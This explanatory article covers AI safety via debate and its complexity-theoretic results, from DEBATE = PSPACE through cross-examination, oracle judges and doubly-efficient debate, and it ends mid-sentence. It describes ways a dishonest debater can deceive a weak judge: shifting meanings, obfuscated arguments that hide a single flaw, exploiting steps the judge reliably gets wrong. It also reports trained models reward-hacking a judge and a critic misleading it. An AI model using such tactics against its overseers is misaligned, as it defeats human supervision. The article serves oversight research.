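# The Computational Power of Debate Protocols for AI Oversight

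## What does it mean for a weak judge to decide a question by debate?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 as a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person, or a weaker AI system standing in for one, reads the argument and picks the winner. The method is meant to address a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, so somebody has to recognise that behaviour, and this gets hard once the system produces code or mathematics that no available person can evaluate in reasonable time. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, lists debate among the most promising candidates for a solution but calls every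 existing version insufficient in at least some way.

We need experiments to find out whether debate works with real people, but mathematics can settle the narrower point of which questions a weak judge answers correctly when both debaters play as well as possible. The 2018 answer comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve.

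### The rules of the game

A yes-or-no question is written as a string x of length n. Alice argues for yes and Bob argues for no. They take turns writing messages for a number of rounds set in advance. The length of the whole transcript must be polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The judge then reads x and the transcript and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping the other.

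The judge here is a deterministic algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used it as a stand-in for a human judge because we can't prove theorems about people as we can about algorithms.

A debate protocol decides the question correctly if the honest debater can force a win whatever the other one does. Write J for the judge's rule, a₁, a₂, … for Alice's messages and b₁, b₂, … for Bob's. The two requirements are then:

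- If the answer is yes: ∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … J(x, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) = "Alice wins".
- If the answer is no: ∀a₁ ∃b₁ ∀a₂ ∃b₂ … J(x, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) = "Bob wins".

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all", so the first line means that Alice has an opening message such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next message such that, and so on, until she wins. Apart from a few conventions, this is the definition in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that the two conditions are complementary. For any x, exactly one debater has a winning strategy, even under a silly judging rule. The task in designing a protocol is to choose J so that the honest debater always has the winning strategy.

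### Three classes of problem

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. An example is finding the fastest route between two addresses on a road map.

NP is the class of problems where a yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a hospital ward has a possible weekly rota that respects every nurse's days off and every rule about rest. Finding such a rota may take a very long search, but anyone given one can check it line by line.

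PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial memory, with no limit on time. One example comes from the children's game in which players take turns naming cities, each starting with the last letter of the one before, with no repeats, until someone gets stuck and loses. In the generalised version, the list of cities and the rule about which may follow which can be anything, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. An algorithm can try every line of play one after another, erasing as it goes, which takes little memory but a very long time. There is no obvious short proof that the first player can win, because a winning strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do. Minea (2019), in *Lecture 26*, shows that this generalised game is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. *Lecture 29*, a set of slides from a University of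 Washington course, compares NP to solitaire, where the player faces a fixed puzzle, and PSPACE to chess, where an opponent reacts.

Each class contains the one before it. Most researchers believe that each is strictly larger, but Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, lists even P versus PSPACE as an open question. If P and PSPACE were equal, the judge could answer every question in PSPACE without debaters.

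### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The 2018 theorem is that debate, with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge, decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. In symbols, DEBATE = PSPACE. One half of the proof starts from formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as this one from the university notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 21*:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)]

Every variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Is the formula true? Let Alice, who says it is, choose the values of the ∃ variables, and let Bob choose the ∀ variable, in the order written. Alice sets x₁ = 1, which takes care of the first bracket for good. Bob picks x₂. Alice then sets x₃ to the opposite of Bob's choice. If Bob played 0, she plays 1 and the second bracket holds; the third holds already, because x₂ is 0. If Bob played 1, she plays 0, and again all three hold. So Alice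 wins against either reply, which is precisely what it means for the formula to be true. (She can still throw the game away. Had she opened with x₁ = 0, Bob would have answered x₂ = 0 and broken the first bracket.)

Changing the last bracket to (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) makes the formula false. Bob sets x₂ = 0, and then the second bracket is true only if x₃ = 1 and the third only if x₃ = 0, so Alice cannot make both true.

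In both games, the judge plugs in three values and checks whether the brackets hold. With 60 variables, the tree of possible games has 2⁶⁰ endings, about a billion billion, but the judge still looks at only one.

To extend this result from formulas to all of PSPACE, it is enough to show that an algorithm can translate any PSPACE problem into such a formula in polynomial time. The translation is itself a fairly intuitive debate. Suppose a machine runs for 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion, and Alice says that it ends by printing "yes". The judge cannot rerun that many steps, but the machine has a small memory, so its complete state at any moment fits in a message.

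Alice writes down the state she claims the machine was in at the halfway point, step 536,870,912. Bob picks the half he disputes. The debate is now about either "the start leads to this midpoint" or "this midpoint leads to the claimed end", a stretch of 2²⁹ steps. Alice names the midpoint of that stretch, Bob picks a half again, and they repeat this until, after 30 halvings, only one step remains. The dispute is then whether the machine goes from one given state to another in a single move. The judge applies the machine's rule once to decide who wins. If a state takes 1,000 characters to write, Alice has written 30,000 characters for a computation of about a billion steps, and Bob has made 30 choices between left and right.

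If Alice's claim about the ending is true, she can name the true midpoint each time, so either half Bob chooses is true and the last step passes the judge's check. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time until a single false step remains, and the judge can see that it is wrong.

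The same game works for any problem in PSPACE because limited memory limits how long a machine can run. A machine with S bits of memory has roughly 2^S possible states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one. So a machine that halts does so within about 2^S steps, and about S halvings are enough. The memory must be polynomial so that the number of rounds is polynomial and each state is short enough to write down.

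Turning this into a formula takes one trick. Written naively, a claim about 2ⁱ steps contains two claims about half as many steps, the formula doubles at every level, and it ends up exponentially long. Both Minea and Bun avoid this by writing the smaller claim once and letting a quantifier range over the two halves:

Ψᵢ(C, C′) = ∃v ∀(s, t) ∈ {(C, v), (v, C′)} Ψᵢ₋₁(s, t)

Here Ψᵢ(C, C′) means "the machine gets from state C to state C′ in at most 2ⁱ steps". The ∃v represents Alice's choice of a midpoint, and the ∀ represents Bob's choice of a half.

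### Why debate goes no further

The other half of the proof concerns how much memory an algorithm needs to work out who wins under optimal play in any debate protocol. All possible transcripts form a tree that branches at each message. The judge's rule gives the winner at the end of each branch. An earlier position is a win for Alice if it is her move and at least one continuation is a win for her, or if it is Bob's move and all continuations are wins for her.

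The tree is far too large to store, but the algorithm only needs to store one transcript at a time. It follows a transcript to its end, notes the result, backs up one message, and tries the next possibility, reusing the same memory. If a debate has 60 messages of 1,000 bits each, there are 2^60,000 possible transcripts, but storing one takes only 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes. The algorithm also needs memory for a few notes at each level and for the judge's own calculation. It would run for a very long time, but PSPACE limits only memory. So every question that debate can decide is in PSPACE. This argument requires the debate to be short. *Lecture 29* explicitly requires a polynomial number of moves, and chess on an n × n board is probably outside PSPACE because a game can last exponentially many moves.

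The mathematics behind this was known before 2018. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that machines alternating between "there exists" and "for all" moves in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The idea of two powerful debaters before a weak judge is also older. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which a judge who flips a few coins needs to read only a constant number of bits of the transcript, with a bounded chance of error.

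Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol that needs no coins. Alice adds every intermediate value of the judge's calculation to the transcript, Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that value. If the calculation has m elementary operations, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. The paper puts this at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. That is optimistic, because a judge whose calculation takes n² operations would read about 43, but both numbers are tiny compared with the input.

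### How power grows with the number of rounds

Short debates are much weaker than long ones. Each extra message adds a quantifier, and the resulting classes form the polynomial hierarchy, whose levels are called Σ₁ᴾ (which is NP), Σ₂ᴾ, Σ₃ᴾ and so on.

| Messages | Class | A claim of this form |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | This rota breaks no rule |
| Alice | NP | Some rota breaks no rule |
| Alice, Bob | Σ₂ᴾ | Some rota still covers every shift, whichever tenth of the nurses fall ill |
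| Alice, Bob, Alice | Σ₃ᴾ | Some rota is such that, whichever tenth fall ill, a few swaps repair it |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | The first player can force a win in the city game |

Nobody has proved that each rung is strictly higher than the last, though most complexity theorists expect it.

### What the judge is trusting

A rota that breaks no rule is convincing no matter who produced it, but Alice's win in a debate supports her answer only on the assumption that Bob would have beaten her if he could. If Bob blunders on the second formula, which is false, by setting x₂ = 1, then all three brackets hold, because each contains x₂. The judge applies the rules perfectly and declares Alice the winner. Her answer is wrong, but nothing in the transcript shows the error.

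Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, defines a method as reaching a complexity class if a polynomial-time human who knew that the model was optimal would be right to trust its answers, even if the human could not verify them. If only answers that the human could verify counted, debate would reach NP rather than PSPACE.

The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally, which takes unlimited computing power. To pick the false half, Bob has to know the machine's actual state at the midpoint. He can find it by simulating the machine, which for 2³⁰ steps takes about a second at a billion steps per second. For 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the debate grows only from 30 rounds to 100, but the simulation would take some 40 trillion years. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identify the need for an honest debater who can simulate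 exponentially many steps as a limitation of the original scheme. The computation also has to be deterministic, or the state at the midpoint has no single correct value.

The judge in the halving game must make no errors, because a single mistake can decide the debate. If the judge reliably gets one kind of step wrong, a dishonest Alice can describe a computation that is correct except at one such step, and that step can lead to a false result. Bob finds the bad step and leads the debate to it, but he loses because the judge accepts it. Random errors are less of a worry because repeating the check makes them rarer, but repetition doesn't help with a mistake the judge makes every time.

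One reader, commenting under Hubinger's post, argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then no machine can play these optimal strategies, so safety arguments about optimal play do not establish the safety of anything developers train. A fair reply in the same discussion is that the classes should not be read too literally. A person can solve a ten-clause instance of an NP-complete problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that task is in P. The classes describe how the resources needed grow with the size of the question, but a human judge's resources are fixed.

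## What does cross-examination add, and what if the judge is a black box?

The halving game behind the PSPACE theorem works only if Alice can write out each state of the machine in full. People debating in ordinary language ran into a similar limit in 2019, when a team at OpenAI tried out debate with human experts in place of AI systems. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over short physics puzzles that confuse most people, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In early free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably pick the right answer.

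### Arguments that shift their meaning

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice plus the air, or the ice alone. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. If the honest debater attacked the spill, the dishonest debater could say he had meant the ice and air together, and if she attacked the displacement, he could say he had meant only the ice. She could try to explain the switch to the judge, but with 250 characters per argument this often failed.

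When there are only two possible meanings, she can ask which one he intends. In the formal version, asking doesn't work. Suppose a machine runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and its memory is too large for the judge to read. Alice falsely claims that it prints "yes". At each halving, she can give only a short description of the midpoint state, and any such description fits a vast number of states.

After a couple of halvings, the dispute is about a stretch that runs from a vague state X through a vague state Y to a vague state Z. Exponentially many readings of Y can follow from some reading of X, and exponentially many can lead to some reading of Z. There may be no reading that does both, but Alice doesn't have to commit to one before Bob chooses which half to attack. She can then choose a reading that makes that half true. Bob can't force her to commit to a single reading with a polynomial number of questions.

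### Questioning a copy that lacks the later context

The remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has not seen what happened afterwards, and copies can't talk to each other. This is easy to do with language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 paper, one can rerun the same model with the later messages deleted from its input.

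With cross-examination, Bob can question copies of Alice as she was before her first move. For example, he can ask, "What was bit i of the memory at step k?" The step number takes 100 bits, and so does a memory address, because a machine can't access more than 2¹⁰⁰ cells in 2¹⁰⁰ steps. So each question is short, even though the full record of the computation could have 2²⁰⁰ entries.

A copy answering such a question doesn't know which half Bob will attack later, so it can't tailor its answer to his choice. If the copies always answer the same question in the same way, their answers form one fixed record of the whole computation. A record that starts correctly and follows the machine's rule at every step must end with the true result. Alice's record ends with a false result, so it must break the rule at some step, and Bob chooses the halves that lead to that step.

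At the end, the judge reads only the few bits involved in one step. If the bits Alice gives match her record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice about that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

Barnes and colleagues work through this argument for a liar whose copies each favour a particular answer, and they link to a separate proof of the general claim. Their argument also needs Bob to know what Alice's copies would say, so they assume that the two debaters are copies of one system and therefore know everything the other knows. That is a strong assumption, since two copies can spend their thinking time on different things. In the 2023 definition, Bob can question the copies privately, so with unlimited computing power he could ask about every entry in the record, although no physical machine could do this for 2²⁰⁰ entries.

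The theorem also leaves no room for evasion because every question is about a single bit, but in a debate in English the liar can reply that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope this would backfire, because the honest debater could quote the evasion as soon as the liar tried to rely on the claim, but they accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the rules. People also can't be copied. One substitute the team proposed, but had not tested, was to have each debater's partner wait outside the room and answer after seeing only the earlier part of the debate.

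### From exponential time to NEXP

The argument so far covers all of EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. This is a firmer gain than PSPACE offers because EXP, unlike PSPACE, is known to be larger than P.

NEXP is the class of problems where a yes answer has an exponentially long proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. For example, suppose a map has 2¹⁰⁰ countries, too many to draw, but a short program can compute whether any two of them share a border. Deciding whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match is a problem in NEXP. A valid colouring would prove that the answer is yes, but it would have to give a colour for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ countries.

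Alice says that such a colouring exists. Bob names two neighbouring countries. The judge runs the program to confirm that they share a border, then asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of the other. If Alice heard both questions, she could make up two different colours. Copies that hear only one question each can't do this, so they have to work from the same colouring. If there are several valid colourings, an honest Alice's copies can all use the one that comes first in alphabetical order. If there are none, any colouring the copies use gives two neighbouring countries the same colour, and Bob names those two.

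A liar might instead let her copies answer at random, so the judge puts each question to ten copies and rules against Alice if any two disagree about the same country. If we give each country the colour that the copies name most often, two neighbours must share a colour, because no valid colouring exists. Bob names that pair. Alice wins only if, for at least one of the two countries, all ten copies give the same less common answer. A less common answer has a probability of at most ½, so she wins at most 2 × (½)¹⁰ of the time, or once in 512 debates.

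The same method works for every problem in NEXP. The record now starts with a guessed proof and continues with the computation that checks it. Bob points to the step that breaks the rule.

### Is NEXP the limit?

Hubinger warns that all the results in his catalogue of methods, which includes cross-examination, are lower bounds. Older work on games comes close to settling the upper bound. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studied two powerful players before a polynomial-time referee, where one or both players may forget their own earlier moves. A forgetful player is much like a debater questioned through copies. According to Feigenbaum's (1998) survey, *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, these games decide exactly NEXP when only the player arguing for yes forgets. If both forget, the result is only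 "almost-tight". The match with cross-examination isn't perfect, because the players in these games can choose a whole strategy at random beforehand and stick to it, whereas copies of a debater make their random choices separately.

If the judge and Bob may question only Alice, there is a short argument that debate can solve only problems in NEXP. A table of Alice's answers to every possible question in every possible position is exponentially long, and an algorithm can use it to compute Bob's best attack in exponential time. The table is therefore a proof of the kind NEXP allows.

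If both debaters can be questioned, debate can probably decide more than NEXP. Swapping the roles of Alice and Bob gives a protocol for coNEXP, which contains the same problems with yes and no exchanged. Debate would then cover both classes, which most complexity theorists expect to differ. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger shows that two related schemes reach a still larger class, all problems that an always-halting program can decide, if messages may contain pointers to texts of any length.

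Barnes and colleagues worried instead that the game might have no equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. A debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of itself, but consistent with its other copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, but teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time.

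This doesn't contradict the theorem. On any question that the protocol decides correctly, the honest debater has a strategy that wins almost every time, and once the honest debater plays it, neither side can gain much by switching strategies. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy, and two systems that are still learning could keep adapting to each other without settling on it.

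### A judge nobody can look inside

So far the judge has been an algorithm that anyone can inspect. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write a person out as a circuit. Complexity theorists model this with an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step without revealing how. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment as a standard oracle, a function from bit strings to 0 or 1 that the debaters and the judge can all call.

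A theorem relativises if it stays true when everyone has access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. This matters for oversight because a proof that depends on the judge's internal workings can't be applied when the judge is a person.

IP = PSPACE, one of the best-known theorems in the field, fails this test. Shamir proved it in the early 1990s for a single prover with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time verifier who flips coins. The prover can convince the verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, but has only a small chance of getting a false one accepted. This seems to make the second debater unnecessary.

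The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results for 0 and 1, but they are also defined for other numbers, such as 17. The verifier tests the prover's claims at random numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so this test almost always exposes a false claim. Human judgment of a plan written in 0s and 1s has no such extension, because it is meaningless to ask whether a plan is acceptable if its fifth bit is 17.

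Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, meaning with probability 1 if coin flips determine the oracle's answers. No proof can therefore extend IP = PSPACE to every oracle. Their example is the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the n-bit questions. An algorithm with little memory can solve it by asking every question in turn and tracking whether the number of yeses is odd or even.

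If n = 60, there are about 10¹⁸ possible questions. A verifier with time for only a million must have some question that it asks with a probability of less than one in a trillion. Flipping the oracle's answer to that question changes the correct result from odd to even. But a prover who carries on as before will convince the verifier almost exactly as often, because the verifier almost never looks at the answer that changed. So the verifier gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

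Two competing debaters solve this problem easily. Alice says the total is odd, and states whether the count in each half of the list is odd or even. If her total is wrong, her claim about at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks such a half. They repeat this on the half he picks. After 60 halvings, one question is left, and the judge puts it to the oracle. With a single prover, the verifier would have to choose the halves itself, and choosing at random could give it as little as a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of reaching the lie.

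DEBATE = PSPACE still holds with an oracle for the same reason. The judge checks only one step, and if that step is an oracle call, the judge makes the call, so nobody needs to translate the oracle into another form.

The pattern repeats at NEXP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that several provers who can't talk to each other can convince a verifier of any true answer to a NEXP problem. Their proof uses the same kind of arithmetic, and Chang and colleagues showed that their own result extends to this setting. Cross-examination also reaches NEXP with oracles, but only by assuming that one debater wants to expose the other and is able to. This is a stronger assumption than the multi-prover theorem needs, since that theorem protects the verifier even if all the provers work together to deceive it.

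The failure with random oracles is relevant to human judges because no one has the code of a human judge. The oracle model describes that situation well, even though a random oracle is a crude stand-in for a person. Chang and colleagues argued that random oracles are a poor guide to ordinary computation, where IP = PSPACE is true, but there the verifier has the code. If the judge is a program, such as a proof checker, methods that look inside it are available again.

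### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also uses "cross-examination" for its coin-free protocol, in which Alice writes out the judge's calculation and Bob points to one faulty step. The protocol needs no copies because the written calculation is short enough to put in the transcript. If the calculation is a circuit of m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits: log₂ m to learn which gate Bob means, one for its value, and two for its inputs.

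If Alice deserves to win, she writes the true values and Bob has nothing to point to. If she deserves to lose, the circuit's true output goes against her. If she writes that output, Bob points to it. If she writes a false value for any gate, Bob points to the first false one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and transcript together, to decide it correctly. Their main theorem is that the problems needing only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means the algorithm also gets a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length and may be very hard to compute.

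One direction follows from the gate-by-gate protocol, because every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate with a judge of polynomial size, and the logarithm of a polynomial is a constant times log n.

For the other direction, a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits read so far, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible runs. If ℓ is 2 log₂ n, that is fewer than n² positions, and the debaters can skip every round the judge would never read. If a later message depends on a skipped round, the honest debater imagines an arbitrary reply. The remaining debate has polynomial length. The hint is a polynomial-size table containing the judge's reading plan.

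The same counting gives a lower bound. Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. Any bit can change the answer, so the judge's plan must be able to reach all million positions. A judge that reads 19 bits can reach only 524,287 positions, so it must read at least 20. The paper's figure of around 20 matches this lower bound, but the protocol needs about 23 bits for this easy problem, since a circuit of roughly a million gates is enough to solve it. For a judge with 10¹² gates, the protocol needs the 43 bits worked out earlier.

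It will be hard to find out how much of that gap is real. A proof that a particular problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits, about 26 for a million-bit input, would imply that every circuit for the problem has at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, so even this small result would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

Letting the judge flip coins would only slightly reduce the number of bits it must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a randomised judge with an error of at most one third must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits if the answer depends on the whole input. This is consistent with the 1995 result of Condon and colleagues, whose judge reads only a constant number of bits, because that result counts bits read from the debate but not those read from the input.

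All of this requires everyone to know the judge's circuit. Bob needs the wiring to find a faulty gate, and the judge needs to know what each gate is supposed to do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges and questions about human values among their open problems. A natural extension is to let some gates be questions to a person, but the judge would then have to read the whole question instead of two input bits. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of research on caffeine and learning, where one such question is whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. A person might need to read the whole study to answer it.

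## What changes when the debaters have limited computing power?

The theorems so far let each debater use the best strategy that exists, however long it takes to compute. Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gave several answers to the objection that no physical machine can play this way.

One reply to the objection was that Hubinger's framework also treats people as able to solve every problem in P. If people can do everything in P and machines can do nothing outside it, no machine can solve a problem that people can't, so at least one of the two assumptions must be dropped. The same discussion includes a defence of idealised proofs in general, on the grounds that it is reasonable to trust a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best policy given unlimited data and computing power, even though no real training run has either.

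Arguments about optimal play don't automatically apply to real models, so researchers need guarantees that hold when debaters play suboptimally.

### What training has shown so far

Some experimental evidence now exists about debaters who are far from optimal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind language model to play both sides of a debate about competition mathematics. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's verdicts as another's reward.) Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique of at most 150 words, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob's is the remainder. The correct answers play no part in the reward, so the researchers could use them to measure what Alice had learned.

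Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% when she trained against Bob, 72.6% when she trained without an opponent, and 77.3% when her reward was based on the correct answers. The judge model gets 66.7% on its own. Training against Bob added only about two points, but it also kept accuracy steady after the peak. Without him, her accuracy fell because the training also rewarded her for wrong answers that the judge accepted. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment with a less capable model and easier problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose even though Bob learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticism.

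Barnes and colleagues had feared that the debaters would endlessly adapt to each other. The DeepMind team also tested for this by playing versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and saw no clear cycling.

How much Bob's skill matters is less certain. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but picking the strongest critiques instead of typical ones made no significant difference. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Arcadia's main experiment covered 28 questions and involved no training, so it is only weak evidence that Bob doesn't need to be well trained.

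In a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that even in theory the verdict is reliable only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Even that is not always enough, because some arguments are too long for Bob to check line by line, as he can with the solution to a contest problem.

### Arguments too large to search

Barnes and colleagues illustrated their 2019 rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, but suppose Alice says nine. She then has to overcount in some part of the range, so she claims that there are five primes up to 10, and then that two of those are greater than 5. The judge can see that only 7 is. Bob could steer the debate to this false sub-claim because he can count the primes up to 20 himself.

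If the range is too long for either debater to count, Alice has to guess her sub-totals, and most of her guesses will be wrong. Bob can pick sub-ranges almost at random until the debate reaches one short enough to count, so errors spread over many sub-claims are easy to catch. Alice is much less likely to be caught if nearly all her sub-claims are true.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaw is. Their simplest illustration uses a very large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says the number is prime, so it has no factor between 2 and its square root. She divides that range into ten parts and says none of them contains a factor. If Bob attacks a part, she divides it into ten again.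 At each stage, nine of the ten claims are true. Bob knows that one is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

Bob is unlikely to find a flaw by guessing, even in a modest argument. Suppose that every claim rests on ten sub-claims and the argument goes six levels deep, which gives a million smallest steps, and that exactly one of these steps is false. If Bob chooses a sub-claim at random at each level, he reaches the false step with probability (1/10)⁶, or once in a million debates. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and names Alice the winner. The judge would need about 690,000 debates for an even chance of seeing the flaw, which is nearly as much work as reading the whole argument.

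Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice's copies don't know where the flaw is either. The judge also can't just take Bob's word that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge would see nearly identical debates in both cases.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool anyone for long. An honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test, so failing to find a mistake is weak evidence that the factoring argument is sound but strong evidence that the proof is. They worried more about their physics puzzles, because they had managed to build obfuscated arguments for every one they were studying. To build one, Alice picks a sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if her main answer is wrong, then argues that it is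 true and that it implies the answer. The flaw is in the sub-claim if it is false and in the inference if it is true, so Bob has about even odds of choosing the flawed part. Alice then repeats the trick at the next level.

Honest arguments in the same debates were not obviously different. The team's partial trees for correct answers contained about 30 claims, even though less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs all 30 claims to be true, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 74% chance of holding.

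Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, which is far below PSPACE or NEXP. As in NP, a yes answer needs a short proof that the judge can check, but in MA the judge may flip coins and occasionally make errors.

### Counting the honest debater's work

In all these cases, Alice can quickly produce a false argument that Bob could refute only with an enormous search. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined doubly-efficient debate, which limits the computation an honest debater needs. The honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, but the honest debater must still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

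The debate is about a procedure M that takes T steps. M can be a program or a list of instructions in plain English, and any step can be a question to a person, which the model treats as an oracle query. The simplest protocol goes like this:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step of M, from a₁ to a_T. Where a step asks a person something, she predicts the answer.
2. Bob names one step t that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
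3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes step t, which takes at most one question to a person. Alice wins if her entry is right, and Bob wins if it is not.

As in the gate-by-gate protocol, an honest Alice passes any check, and if the final answer is false, at least one entry is faulty. Bob can find a faulty entry by running M himself. Each debater runs M about once, which takes on the order of T log T operations. The logarithmic factor comes from keeping track of a position in M's memory.

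Suppose checking a long contract takes 10,000 separate human judgments. Alice predicts all of them, Bob disputes one, and a lawyer makes only that judgment. The lawyer would still make only one if the contract required a million. An obfuscated argument wouldn't help Alice here because Bob has enough computing power to examine every step.

Alice can also open by proposing a solution, such as a plan with a justification for each part, and M then checks it. The time limit does not include finding the solution. This extends the result to every problem in NP, with human judgment available as an oracle.

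The debaters need to know how people would judge a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can predict this very accurately for any question, but acknowledge that this may overestimate the debaters' abilities.

### When people don't all give the same answer

If three quarters of reviewers would say that a study is flawed, there is no single answer for Alice to predict. In the version for noisy judgments, she states a probability at each step, here ¾. The debaters then choose the recorded answer at random. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1 through a copy that doesn't see the other number. They add the two numbers, keep the fractional part, and record a yes if it is at most ¾. The draw is fair as long as at least one side chooses its number at random.

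If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge puts that one question to many people and compares the share who answer yes with Alice's probability. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record decides the debate and the judge asks nobody.

This leaves Alice a way to cheat. She can shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over T steps, shifts of about 1/T each can change the final result substantially. So Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the theorem to procedures that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes in the answers can affect the outcome. Write O for the true pattern of human answers and O′ for any other pattern. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input,

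|P(M says yes under O) − P(M says yes under O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

A procedure that picks one of 1,000 questions at random and returns its answer has a K of about 1. K is much larger for a procedure that returns yes only if all 1,000 answers are yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.9%, this procedure returns yes 36.8% of the time, but at 99.8% it does so only 13.5% of the time. Lowering the probability for each answer by 0.1 percentage points lowers the chance of a final yes by 23 points, so K is at least 230.

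Under the theorem, the judge of a K-Lipschitz procedure needs a number of human answers proportional to K², however large T is. A true claim then wins at least three fifths of the time, and a false one at most two fifths. With the proposed solutions described above, this version covers problems in MA whose checking procedure is K-Lipschitz, so it comes close to the upper limit that Barnes and Christiano described.

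For K = 1, the paper's formulas give d = 150 and

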